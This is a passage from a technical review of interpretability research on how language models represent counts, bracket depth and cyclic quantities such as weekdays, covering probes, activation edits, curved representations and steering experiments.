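| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 |

Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so only large differences in this table mean much.

Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80 percent to below 20 percent as the list grew by a tenth of the model's capacity, or about five items for a model that counts to 50. If the count had slowly become less precise, accuracy would have fallen more gradually. For example, if errors were normally distributed with a spread proportional to the count, the list would have to become about five times as long for the share of exact answers to fall from 80 to 20 percent.

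Part of the count can stay correct past the limit. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers in that range, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct. The same error was common when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words, so it doesn't come from writing the final digits. But this model reasons before it answers, so it may lose the hundred somewhere in its reasoning.

Capacity also depends on the symbols in the list. One frontier model counted the letter a up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. A counter that worked on abstract items would not show this difference. But across 16 models and 11 list formats, the choice of model explained 77 percent of the variance in log capacity, and the format explained 6 percent.

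### A readable count beside a wrong answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) studied much shorter lists in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When the prompt repeated "apple" ten times, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes recovered the number of repetitions with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onward.

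To find where the wrong answer arises, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate activation. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number was 12 before the feed-forward part of layer 14 (of 16) and 8 after it. In the other two failing models, feed-forward layers at a similar relative depth wrote the wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count correctly and that a late feed-forward layer then overwrites it.

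The removal tests support this conclusion less well in Llama-3.2-1B than in another model. Setting the layer's output to zero in Llama never turned a wrong answer into the right one. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words. The logit lens also gave 12 before this layer for every length tested from 8 to 15, so it showed no correct count for the layer to overwrite.

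Llama-3.2-3B recovered more. Venkatesh either set the late layer's output to zero or replaced it with its average on lists of ten different words:

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the layer's output at zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Answer with the average output | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

With the average output, every answer was within one of the true count, so at least an approximate count must reach the output by another route. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words also made this model count ten words correctly. None of these separators helped Llama-3.2-1B.

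*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models on lists of 3 to 15 different words. The models made different kinds of errors on identical prompts. Qwen2.5-32B always counted lists of ten common words correctly, but it was right only 5 percent of the time on lists of eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. Llama-3.1-70B mostly undercounted.

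When a model miscounted, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent for a probe trained on scrambled labels. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to reverse the effect of a late feed-forward layer by multiplying its output by −0.5. This corrected 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2-27B, even though Gemma also tends to replace odd numbers with even ones. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A late layer overwriting the count therefore explains the errors of only particular models, at best.

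Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, explains the gap geometrically. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, the direction from which a probe reads the count is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that the output step uses for digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any internal quantity would pass this test.

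Garcia's retraining experiments are more informative. Retraining only the output vectors for the nine digits raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose among those digits. With these vectors, it scored 60.3 percent when it could choose any token in its vocabulary, but zero when it generated its answer freely. Small trained changes to its attention layers raised accuracy in free generation from 7.2 to 83.1 percent. This suggests that the problem lies partly in how attention brings the count to the last token, although the training could also have improved the model's counting.

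### Count or length

In Venkatesh's probe data, only the number of repeated words varies, so the count rises with the length of the list, the position of the last token, and the repeated word's share of the prompt. A single attention head that weights all tokens equally can compute that share. If the prompt has 30 other tokens and n copies of the word, the share is n/(n + 30), which explains 99 percent of the variance in n for n between 3 and 15. An untrained network might do nearly as well, as one did for bracket depth in Pythia-1B.

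For counts from 3 to 15, a probe with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of about 0.4, so its estimate usually rounds to the right number. For counts from 1 to 100, the same R² means a typical error of about three items. A near-perfect R² on short lists is therefore poor evidence that a model has an exact count of 50 or 100 items.

Ait Hou and colleagues used 40 lists of each length, which makes the probe less likely to have memorized them, but longer lists still have higher counts. They provide evidence against the simplest correlate, the number of tokens. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item.

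Their probe also failed to extrapolate. When they trained it on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every longer list. When they left only one count between 11 and 14 out of the training data, it still predicted that count correctly more than 70 percent of the time. If the model represented the count as a magnitude along one direction, the probe should have extrapolated better. The result fits a curved representation, like the one for the number of characters in a line, or one that covers only a limited range of counts.

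Garcia used a better design, varying the count separately from passage length, the number of distracting animals and spacing. But the probe read an average over the tokens that mentioned the counted animal, whereas the model has to answer from the last token. The probe's R² was already 0.977 at layer 0, so it may be reading a simple correlate of the count that requires little computation.

### Editing the count

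Dai and Fan studied six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For counts within each model's counting capacity, a linear readout from the last prompt token had an R² of at least 0.94 at all four network depths they tested. At its best depth, early in the network, the readout rounded to the nearest integer matched the true count in 69 to 96 percent of cases. By the last layer, this share had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

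Past the limit, the early readout still rose with the true count in all six models, but more slowly, by 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five of them. The last-layer readout fell as the count rose. No readout gave the exact count more than 11 percent of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often. This suggests that for long lists the models represent the count only approximately.

However, Dai and Fan fitted these readouts on lists within the models' capacity. The failed extrapolation on short lists shows that such a readout can flatten even when another probe can read the longer counts. Fitting a new probe on lists past the limit would show whether the exact count has disappeared or only moved off the original line.

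The researchers also tested whether the models use the count that the readout finds. When they moved the activation at the last prompt token along the count direction to the value for a different count, the answer almost never changed, at any depth in any model. Replacing the whole final-layer activation with one from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials per model. The transferred information lay mostly among the output vectors for numbers, as it did when a model copied a number from its prompt. The last token therefore ends up holding an answer in a general format for numbers, and the readable count direction plays no detectable part in producing it.

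Editing the activations at the list items had more effect. At a middle layer, Dai and Fan changed each item's activation so that its count-related part matched that of an item up to eight places earlier or later. In three models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4-26B, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each place shifted. Random changes of the same size mostly had little effect or moved the answer the other way. In the other three models the answer barely moved, and past the counting limit the effect almost disappeared in all six.

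These edits show that something related to the count and spread across the items influences the answer. They don't show that the count is a magnitude along one direction, because they covered 8 to 16 dimensions in the three responsive models.

In another experiment, Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a list of a different length, then added more items. If a 20-item list receives activations from a 30-item list and five items are added, a model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35, while one that recounts the text should answer 25. The answer was exactly the transplanted count plus the added items in 7 of 18 trials with gpt-oss-120b, 9 of 20 with Gemma 4-26B and 10 of 13 with gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the last one, two or four items transferred nothing, so the running count is not stored in a single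 activation that the next item updates.

Transplanting activations from a list with the same number of items but different text before it left the answer unchanged, so the activations don't simply carry a position in the prompt. But when the items are identical, the count always equals the length of the list, so no edit on such lists can show which of the two the activations carry.

### The experiment that would separate them

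Distinguishing a stored count from a correlate of length requires lists in which the number of target items varies independently of the total. Dai and Fan built such lists by mixing a target item with distractors. Separate probes could read the count and the length, in most cases along nearly perpendicular directions. The models' own accuracy fell to between 10 and 48 percent, at counts they handled easily when all items were identical. A possible theoretical reason is that getting the last digit of a count right requires determining whether the count is odd or even, and C-RASP programs can do this from position codes only when all the tokens are alike.

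The readout fitted on identical items did not work on the mixed lists, so it may have measured list length or some other quantity specific to lists of identical items. A new readout fitted on the mixed lists gave the exact count only 19 to 29 percent of the time, and was more accurate than the models' own answers in three of the six cases.

These readouts show that the models hold some information about the count apart from length, but not that the models use it. Applying the mid-layer edits to mixed lists would settle whether they do. For a list with 12 target items out of 40, researchers could first transplant the count-related part of the activations from a list with 20 targets out of 40, then the length-related part from a list with 12 targets out of 60.

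| Edit | Answer if the model uses a stored count | Answer if the model uses length |
|---|---|---|
| Count part from 20 of 40 | Moves from 12 towards 20 | No change |
| Length part from 12 of 60 | Stays at 12 | Rises |

The targets' positions should vary across lists so that position can't substitute for the count. Repeating the edits on lists that the model miscounts would test the claim that a correct count exists but fails to reach the output. If the claim is right, an edit that strengthens the count's route to the last token should correct the answer on new lists without further training.

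### Why written reasoning helps with some lists

Written reasoning did not reliably help models count identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The effect varied widely across models. Reasoning raised capacity by 64 and 113 percent in the two gpt-oss models, but lowered it by 40 percent in Gemma 4-26B because the model kept recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

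Reasoning helps much more when the items differ. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 records about different cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. In twelve comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and zero for twenty.

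Shan and colleagues traced the difference to attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When these models answer immediately, some heads spread their attention over all the records at once. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could tell which record an activation came from only 46 percent of the time. With reasoning on, the model lists the records one by one, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record. A classifier could then identify a listed item's place in the sequence from its activations 98 percent of the time.

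Disabling these heads made the models fail to list the next record more often, by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads. Once the list was complete, the models relied on it for the total. Erasing the activations of the written list reduced accuracy from 97 to 1 percent in Qwen and from 70 to 15 percent in Gemma, while erasing those of the original records left it unchanged.

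Different records make this possible because each one marks a place in the text. After writing "Paris", the model can find the Paris record in the passage and continue from there. After writing "item 17: a" for a string of identical letters, it has no distinctive text to look for, so it can lose its place. Dai and Fan also found that three models could follow pointer chains and update written values at loads up to several times their counting capacities, so the length of the reasoning itself is not the obstacle.

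Listing is still not perfectly reliable. If the model has a 2 percent chance of missing each record, it lists all 20 correctly only 67 percent of the time. Accuracy with reasoning fell in longer passages, where finding each record is harder.

Shan and colleagues also looked for an internal counter using lists without numbers. They copied the activations from one item into the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, the model then skipped to the item after the copied one. They interpret the copied activations as counter states. However, they acknowledge that the activations also contain the city's name, so the model could use the name, rather than a count, to find the next item. Copying between lists with the same cities in different orders would distinguish these explanations.

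### Competing components in bracket completion

*Failure by Interference* traces errors in closing parentheses to competition between parts of the model. The models had to complete lines such as `print(str(str(123` with a single token containing the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. Each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributes to the scores of the possible tokens. The study counted a head or neuron as sound if it favoured the right token at least 70 percent of the time for at least two of the four numbers.

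Few components were reliable. In GPT-2 XL, 38 of the 1,200 attention heads were reliable for exactly one number of parentheses, three for two numbers, one for three, and none for all four. In CodeLlama-7b, the only model of the seven that specializes in code, a single head was nearly perfect for all four numbers and did better than the full model, which averaged 96 percent. This head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

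Many unreliable signals can together outweigh a correct one. For example, if a reliable head adds 2 to the score of `))))` while unreliable components together add 3 to the score of `)))`, the model predicts `)))`. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 raises its contribution to 3.2, which is enough to change the prediction to `))))`.

The researchers strengthened attention heads using multipliers between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from zero to about 100 percent. With up to 60 heads strengthened, all seven models reached about 100 percent on every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on four. Strengthening 20 heads in each of the three largest models had little effect on general coding scores, apart from a gain in Llama2-7b.

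Strengthening feed-forward neurons worked much less well. A neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector, so it often promotes wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes a single parenthesis when it subtracts its vector, but promotes both three and four parentheses when it adds it.

These results show that heads that write directly to the output can carry enough information for the right answer, but not that they measure nesting depth. Every test line with the same number of open parentheses has the same form, and none contains a pair that has already closed. Depth, the number of openers and the length of the line therefore rise together, and a head that responded to any of them would look equally sound. Adding completed pairs, as in `print(str(len("a")`, would help separate them.

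### Long bracket strings

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reasoning models could tell if strings of up to 500 brackets, of three types, were properly nested. The models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current frontier models.

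Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a floor. For the larger models, the floor was close to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The smaller models ended up near zero because they often failed to finish an answer. At 100 brackets, in the best-fitting analysis, the 32-billion-parameter model kept about 11 percent of its initial advantage over the floor, and the 70-billion-parameter model kept about 5 percent. These figures depend heavily on the fit. Assuming the same floor for every model gives a much slower decline and a clearer benefit from size.

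The task also doesn't require a stack. Laber and colleagues made each invalid string by deleting one bracket from a valid string, which leaves unequal numbers of openers and closers for one bracket type. A model could detect every invalid string by keeping three counts, one for each type, without checking how the brackets nest. Adding strings such as `([)]` would test whether these models track the order of the open brackets.

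## Whether such codes contradict the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. One is that every feature, meaning every property a model keeps track of, lies along a single direction. The other is that a model's state is a sparse sum of features:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{j \in J} a_j \mathbf{c}_j,$$

where J is the small set of features active at the moment, $\mathbf{c}_j$ is a feature's direction and $a_j$ is its strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate the claims and dispute only the one about single directions.

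| Code | Does each feature have one direction? | Is the state a sparse sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth as a magnitude along one direction | Yes | Yes |
| Character count on a curve | No | Yes, the curve is one term in the sum |
| Stack as a sum of slot vectors | Yes, one for each bracket type in each slot | Yes, if few slots are full |
| Sequence stored at layered magnitudes | No, all positions share the same directions | A sum, but its terms can't be read separately |

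An additive stack code therefore fits the hypothesis. With twenty bracket types and ten slots, there are 200 directions, of which at most ten are active at once. But a plain list of 200 directions doesn't show that they could all come from ten slot vectors and twenty type vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds shared structure of this kind in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The linear probe directions there are projections of a code that combines slots with their contents.

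### When a feature needs several dimensions

Two numbers stored side by side also take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a single two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts **a** and **b** that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**)p(**b**). The latitude and longitude of place names are an example.
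- The parts are never active together. An example is a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature **f** comes to each:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{b}), \qquad M_\varepsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c} P\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right).$$

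S is the least information that one part of a feature gives about the other, across all ways of splitting the feature in two. M is the largest share of the feature's points that fit inside a thin flat band, where one coordinate is close to zero. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

With seven equally common days of the week and ε = 0.1, M is 86 percent if each day has its own direction, because six of the seven days have a coordinate of zero along Monday's direction. If the days are instead evenly spaced around a circle, no band holds more than two of them, so M is 29 percent. S is high for the circle because a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

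### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two measures.

When asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions. Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 month questions and 31 weekday questions. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 right, about what guessing would give, even though it also has circular representations of months and weekdays.

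To test whether the larger models use the circles, the researchers found a plane in which the day or month named in the question lies on a circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

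The plane is therefore enough to represent the day of the week. But seven separate rays in that plane could produce the same answers, since each answer has to be one of seven days. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" give some evidence of a continuous circle, because their activations lay between those for Monday and Tuesday. That experiment did not test whether the model uses the points in between.

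### Does a count on a curve qualify?

A count represented along a smooth curve, as in Haiku, should qualify as irreducible. Its coordinates all depend on the same number, so they are far from independent, and no coordinate stays near zero over most of the range.

A very similar code can be reducible under the same definition, though. The simplified three-head counter moves along one axis at a time, with corners at 50 and 100 characters. If the zero point is moved to the first corner, the first coordinate is nonzero only before 50 characters and the other two only after it, so the path is reducible. Rounding its corners would make it irreducible without changing much about how the model counts.

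The size of the bend also doesn't affect either measure, except where noise hides the bend. A nearly straight code for bracket depth could therefore count as irreducible even if later layers read only its straight part. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't account for interventions.

The definition treats the slots of a stack as ordinary features. A slot holds only one bracket type at a time, so the vectors for its types are never active together.

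### The wider meaning of "linear"

Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the number of dimensions is the less important issue. He defines a representation as linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. A curve can satisfy both conditions. Each point on it then lies on a ray from the origin, and a vector's angle gives the feature's value while its length gives the intensity.

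Engels and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and say that by "not linear" they mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension. In GPT-2, the radius of the circles varies with intensity, so the whole structure is a cone.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the features that tile it as two descriptions of one object. Only a few of the ten character-count features are active at once, so the original hypothesis describes the curve fairly well if each range of counts is a feature. But the description in terms of features is more complex, which they call a "complexity tax". One rotation of the curve explains how an attention head compares the count with the line width, while the same explanation using separate features needs a list of interactions between pairs of ranges.

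Olah's condition on scaling gives a testable prediction about counters. If depth is a magnitude along one direction, doubling the stored vector turns depth 2 into depth 4. If it is instead a position on a curve, the depth should stay at 2 and the model's confidence in it should increase.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) developed a related test that doesn't require knowing the feature in advance. It compares an activation with its tangent space, the directions in which nearby activations vary. If the vector (3, 4) lies on a ray from the origin, activations vary along (0.6, 0.8), and projecting the vector onto that direction leaves it unchanged. On a circle centered at the origin, activations near the same vector vary along (−0.8, 0.6), so the projection is zero.

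They checked the method on a small network that added numbers modulo 53 and also reconstructed a list of eight numbers. The network used two circles to do the addition. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network could still reconstruct the list, but its addition accuracy fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition and badly damaged the reconstruction.

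Results in language models were mixed. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone revealed the relevant words at least as well as the full activation on all six sets of tests. On intermediate results in arithmetic, the perpendicular part worked better than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B, while in LLaMA-3.2 3B either part alone did worse. Mackey and colleagues also cite Hindupur and colleagues (2026), who argue that models interact with such curves mainly in linear ways.

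The test misses curved features that satisfy Olah's definition. If a circle also varies in intensity, the ray through each point is one of the directions in which activations vary, so the projection leaves the vector unchanged. The test would therefore classify a cone like the one in GPT-2 as linear. It detects only curves along which the activation vectors keep a fixed length.

### A code that no direction isolates

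The harder counterexample comes from GRUs, recurrent networks that use learned gates to control how much of each new input enters the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 types, and repeat them.

The smallest networks store each token at a scale set by its position. Suppose `a` adds 1 to the state when it comes first, 0.1 when it comes second and 0.01 when it comes third, while `b` adds nothing. The network then stores the string `aba` as 1.01.

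| Stored number | Second token |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01 | `b` |
| 0.1 or 0.11 | `a` |
| 1 or 1.01 | `b` |
| 1.1 or 1.11 | `a` |

The second token alternates as the number rises, so no single threshold can identify it. A network can still recover the string by peeling off one token at a time. It compares the number with 1 to get the first token, subtracts that token's contribution, and compares the rest with 0.1 to get the second. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of code an onion representation.

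They tested for it by replacing the token at position j. With learned vectors **e** for the tokens, they changed the state **h** to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{s}_j \odot (\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{old}}), \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \mathbf{g}\gamma^{\,j} + \boldsymbol{\beta} j + \mathbf{b},$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the scale $\mathbf{s}_j$ depends only on position. They compared this with swapping a linear subspace reserved for one position, or for a pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

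| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for a token pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change of scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The evidence for a layered code is that the change of scale works in the small networks where both kinds of subspace fail. It also works in large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses a layered code. Probes designed to read the whole sequence from the 64-unit state at once also failed, even nonlinear ones, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

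Lack of space only partly explains the layered code, since writing each of nine tokens in binary takes 45 dimensions, which would fit in 64. Small networks used linear subspaces when they didn't receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. The layered code seems to depend on this feedback, which identifies what to subtract next.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a variant of the onion code in a 128-unit recurrent network that repeats English words. Each speech sound's contribution shrinks and rotates with its position. Edits that changed one sound to turn a real word into an invented one worked 72 percent of the time using a formula with rotation, compared with 63 percent using the onion formula and at most 17 percent using subspaces. A rotation large enough to make positions perpendicular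 would give each position its own subspace, so layered and linear codes may be two ends of a range. This result comes from one network, and adding rotation to the original onion formula made it slightly worse.

### Layered codes in transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn layered codes but did not test this. Attention could easily produce such a code. If a head's scores fall by 0.69 for each step back in the text, softmax halves the weight at each step, and the head outputs a sum of tokens at steadily shrinking scales. The code would also suit a stack, whose contents are read in reverse order, as long as the network could remove brackets that have closed.

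None of the bracket experiments has found a layered code. The closest is the stack code in Pythia-1B, but its vectors grow far too slowly from slot to slot for the top bracket to outweigh the rest. A transformer also has less need for such a code because it can look up earlier tokens directly.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that the length of activation vectors reflects a word's depth in the grammatical structure of a sentence. It offers this as a working hypothesis for models with standard layer normalization. Even if the hypothesis is right, using one length to represent one depth is more like a direction code than like a code that stores several tokens in layers.

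### Why training produces curves

Theories of curved codes differ over whether the curve comes from the training text or from what the model has to compute. Karkada and colleagues derive circles and rippled curves from how often words occur together in the training text. When they deleted the statistics on how often months occur with each other, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words make up for the missing data. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

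*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry is a way of swapping words that leaves their co-occurrence statistics unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. Storan and colleagues prove that the symmetry determines which wave-like functions make up the embedding, and the text determines how strong each one is. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where shifting all chords by the same interval or mirroring them changes the statistics only slightly. The predicted positions matched the chord embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetry is rotation, and the activations of five of seven language models showed the predicted waves on a sphere.

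*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that the cosine similarity of two activations can encode the shortest distance between them along the curve, and so how closely related the two values are.

GPT-2 supports the text-based theories, since it has circles for days and months but can't do arithmetic with them. However, text is not the whole explanation. *Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, a modern kind of recurrent network, on a task that uses tokens to name positions in a sequence. Models with state-space layers arranged these tokens along a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other, but transformers did not. Bracket depth is also harder to explain with these theories because, like a character count, it is not a word.

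### Which disagreements experiments can settle

Whether a circle contradicts the hypothesis is a question about the word "linear", and Engels and Olah agree on the geometry. The choice between a curve and the features that tile it is also mostly one of convenience, as long as both reproduce the same activations. Other disagreements predict different results:

| Question | Experiment | Possible results |
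|---|---|---|
| Is depth a magnitude or a position on a curve? | Lengthen only the part of the activation that stores depth | The model acts as if more brackets were open, or as if the depth were unchanged |
| Does the model use the bend in a curve? | Change the curve's coordinates while keeping a linear probe's reading fixed | The prediction changes, or it stays the same |
| Do stack slots have their own subspaces? | Copy one slot's subspace from another string | Only that slot's bracket changes, or no subspace has this effect |
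| Does the curve come from the text or from the computation? | Train on the same text with a different task or architecture | The curve stays the same, or it changes shape |

The counting models of Shaffy and colleagues partly answer the last question, since the same architecture produced a nearly straight or a strongly curved code depending on how it had to output the count.

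## What probes, sparse autoencoders and steering recover

Suppose a model stores the counts from 1 to 12 on a circle, 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock. Count c lies at the point (cos 30c°, sin 30c°), so the vector that moves count 1 to count 2 is (−0.37, 0.37). Adding the same vector to count 7, which lies at (−0.87, −0.50), gives (−1.23, −0.13). That point is at an angle of 186 degrees, which corresponds to a count of 6.2, so the vector that adds 1 at count 1 subtracts about 0.8 at count 7.

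| Starting count | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count after adding the vector | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

Averaging the steps between counts doesn't give a direction that raises every count. The average of the eleven steps from 1 to 12 is one eleventh as long as a single step and points towards 9.5. A linear probe for the count finds the same direction, with an R² of 0.63. Steering along it raises counts from 4 to 9, lowers counts from 10 to 12, and moves counts from 1 to 3 backwards through 12.

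Removing a single direction can mislead too. Without the horizontal axis, only the height of each point remains. Counts 1 and 5 then have the same height, as do 2 and 4, 6 and 12, 7 and 11, and 8 and 10, while 3 and 9 each keep a unique height. This removes less than a quarter of the information about the count, and the height still determines whether the count is between 1 and 5. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after the removal, it may therefore still be using the count. Both axes must be removed to erase the count.

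The same steering vector works everywhere on a straight line, but on any curve that turns through more than 90 degrees, a vector that points forward on one stretch points partly backward on another. A closed circle is an extreme case of this problem.

### Steering in a straight line or along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged its activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two answers, along either the curve or the straight line.

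The probability moved through the intermediate days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Such jumps can happen on the clock, where a straight path from 1 to 7 passes through the centre of the circle, so its angle stays at 1 until the centre and then flips to 7.

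Straight paths also took the output probabilities about 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs, on average across weekdays, months, letters and ages. In the reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

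These interventions took place at layer 28 of 32, where the model's output is nearly fixed, so they reveal more about how the model represents an answer it is about to output than about how it updates a running count. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths with a numerical quantity between 300 and 700.

The best direction can also vary for properties that aren't ordered quantities. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided the activations for a behavioural trait into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector computed from all the data.

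Steering along a curve usually requires more prior knowledge than straight-line steering. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that existing methods require researchers to have a labelled average for each value and to know whether the values form a line or a loop. Their method needs neither. It reliably produced the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than other methods' paths only on tasks with fewer possible answers.

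### Steering counts in a vision-language model

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, steered InternVL2-1B, a model that answers questions about images, as it counted one to nine objects. They trained a linear classifier to read the count from the activation at the last prompt token, with one weight vector **w** per count. If the true count was y and the model had answered ŷ, they changed the activation **x**, which has n entries, to

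$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{w}_y - \mathbf{w}_{\hat y}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_y - \mathbf{w}_{\hat y}\rVert}.$$

On images with objects of different colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 percent to a peak near 46 percent. Accuracy on two other image sets rose by 6 to 8 points. Steering helped over a broad range of α, but beyond that range it lowered accuracy below the unsteered level. On one image set this happened at about α = 45. Steering in random directions either made little difference or lowered accuracy.

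The useful steps were not especially small. The added vector is as long as the activation when α = √n, where n is the number of entries in the activation. For a language model this size, n is roughly 900, so the two lengths match at an α of about 30. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the classifier's direction is a good local approximation that breaks down at larger distances. A curved code would explain this, but large random changes also lowered accuracy, so the drop in accuracy at high α doesn't establish that the code is curved.

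The probes provide better evidence of curvature. Across four models, a probe that read the count as a single number did poorly, especially in later layers. Both the classifier and a probe that read the count from an angle in a plane scored above 80 percent.

The steering experiment also used the correct answer to choose the direction, so it shows that the direction can push the model towards a chosen answer, but not that the model already had the right count. Pushing the model towards randomly chosen wrong counts would be a more informative comparison than pushing it in random directions. Because counts were limited to nine, the experiment can't show what happens outside the classifier's training range.

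### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

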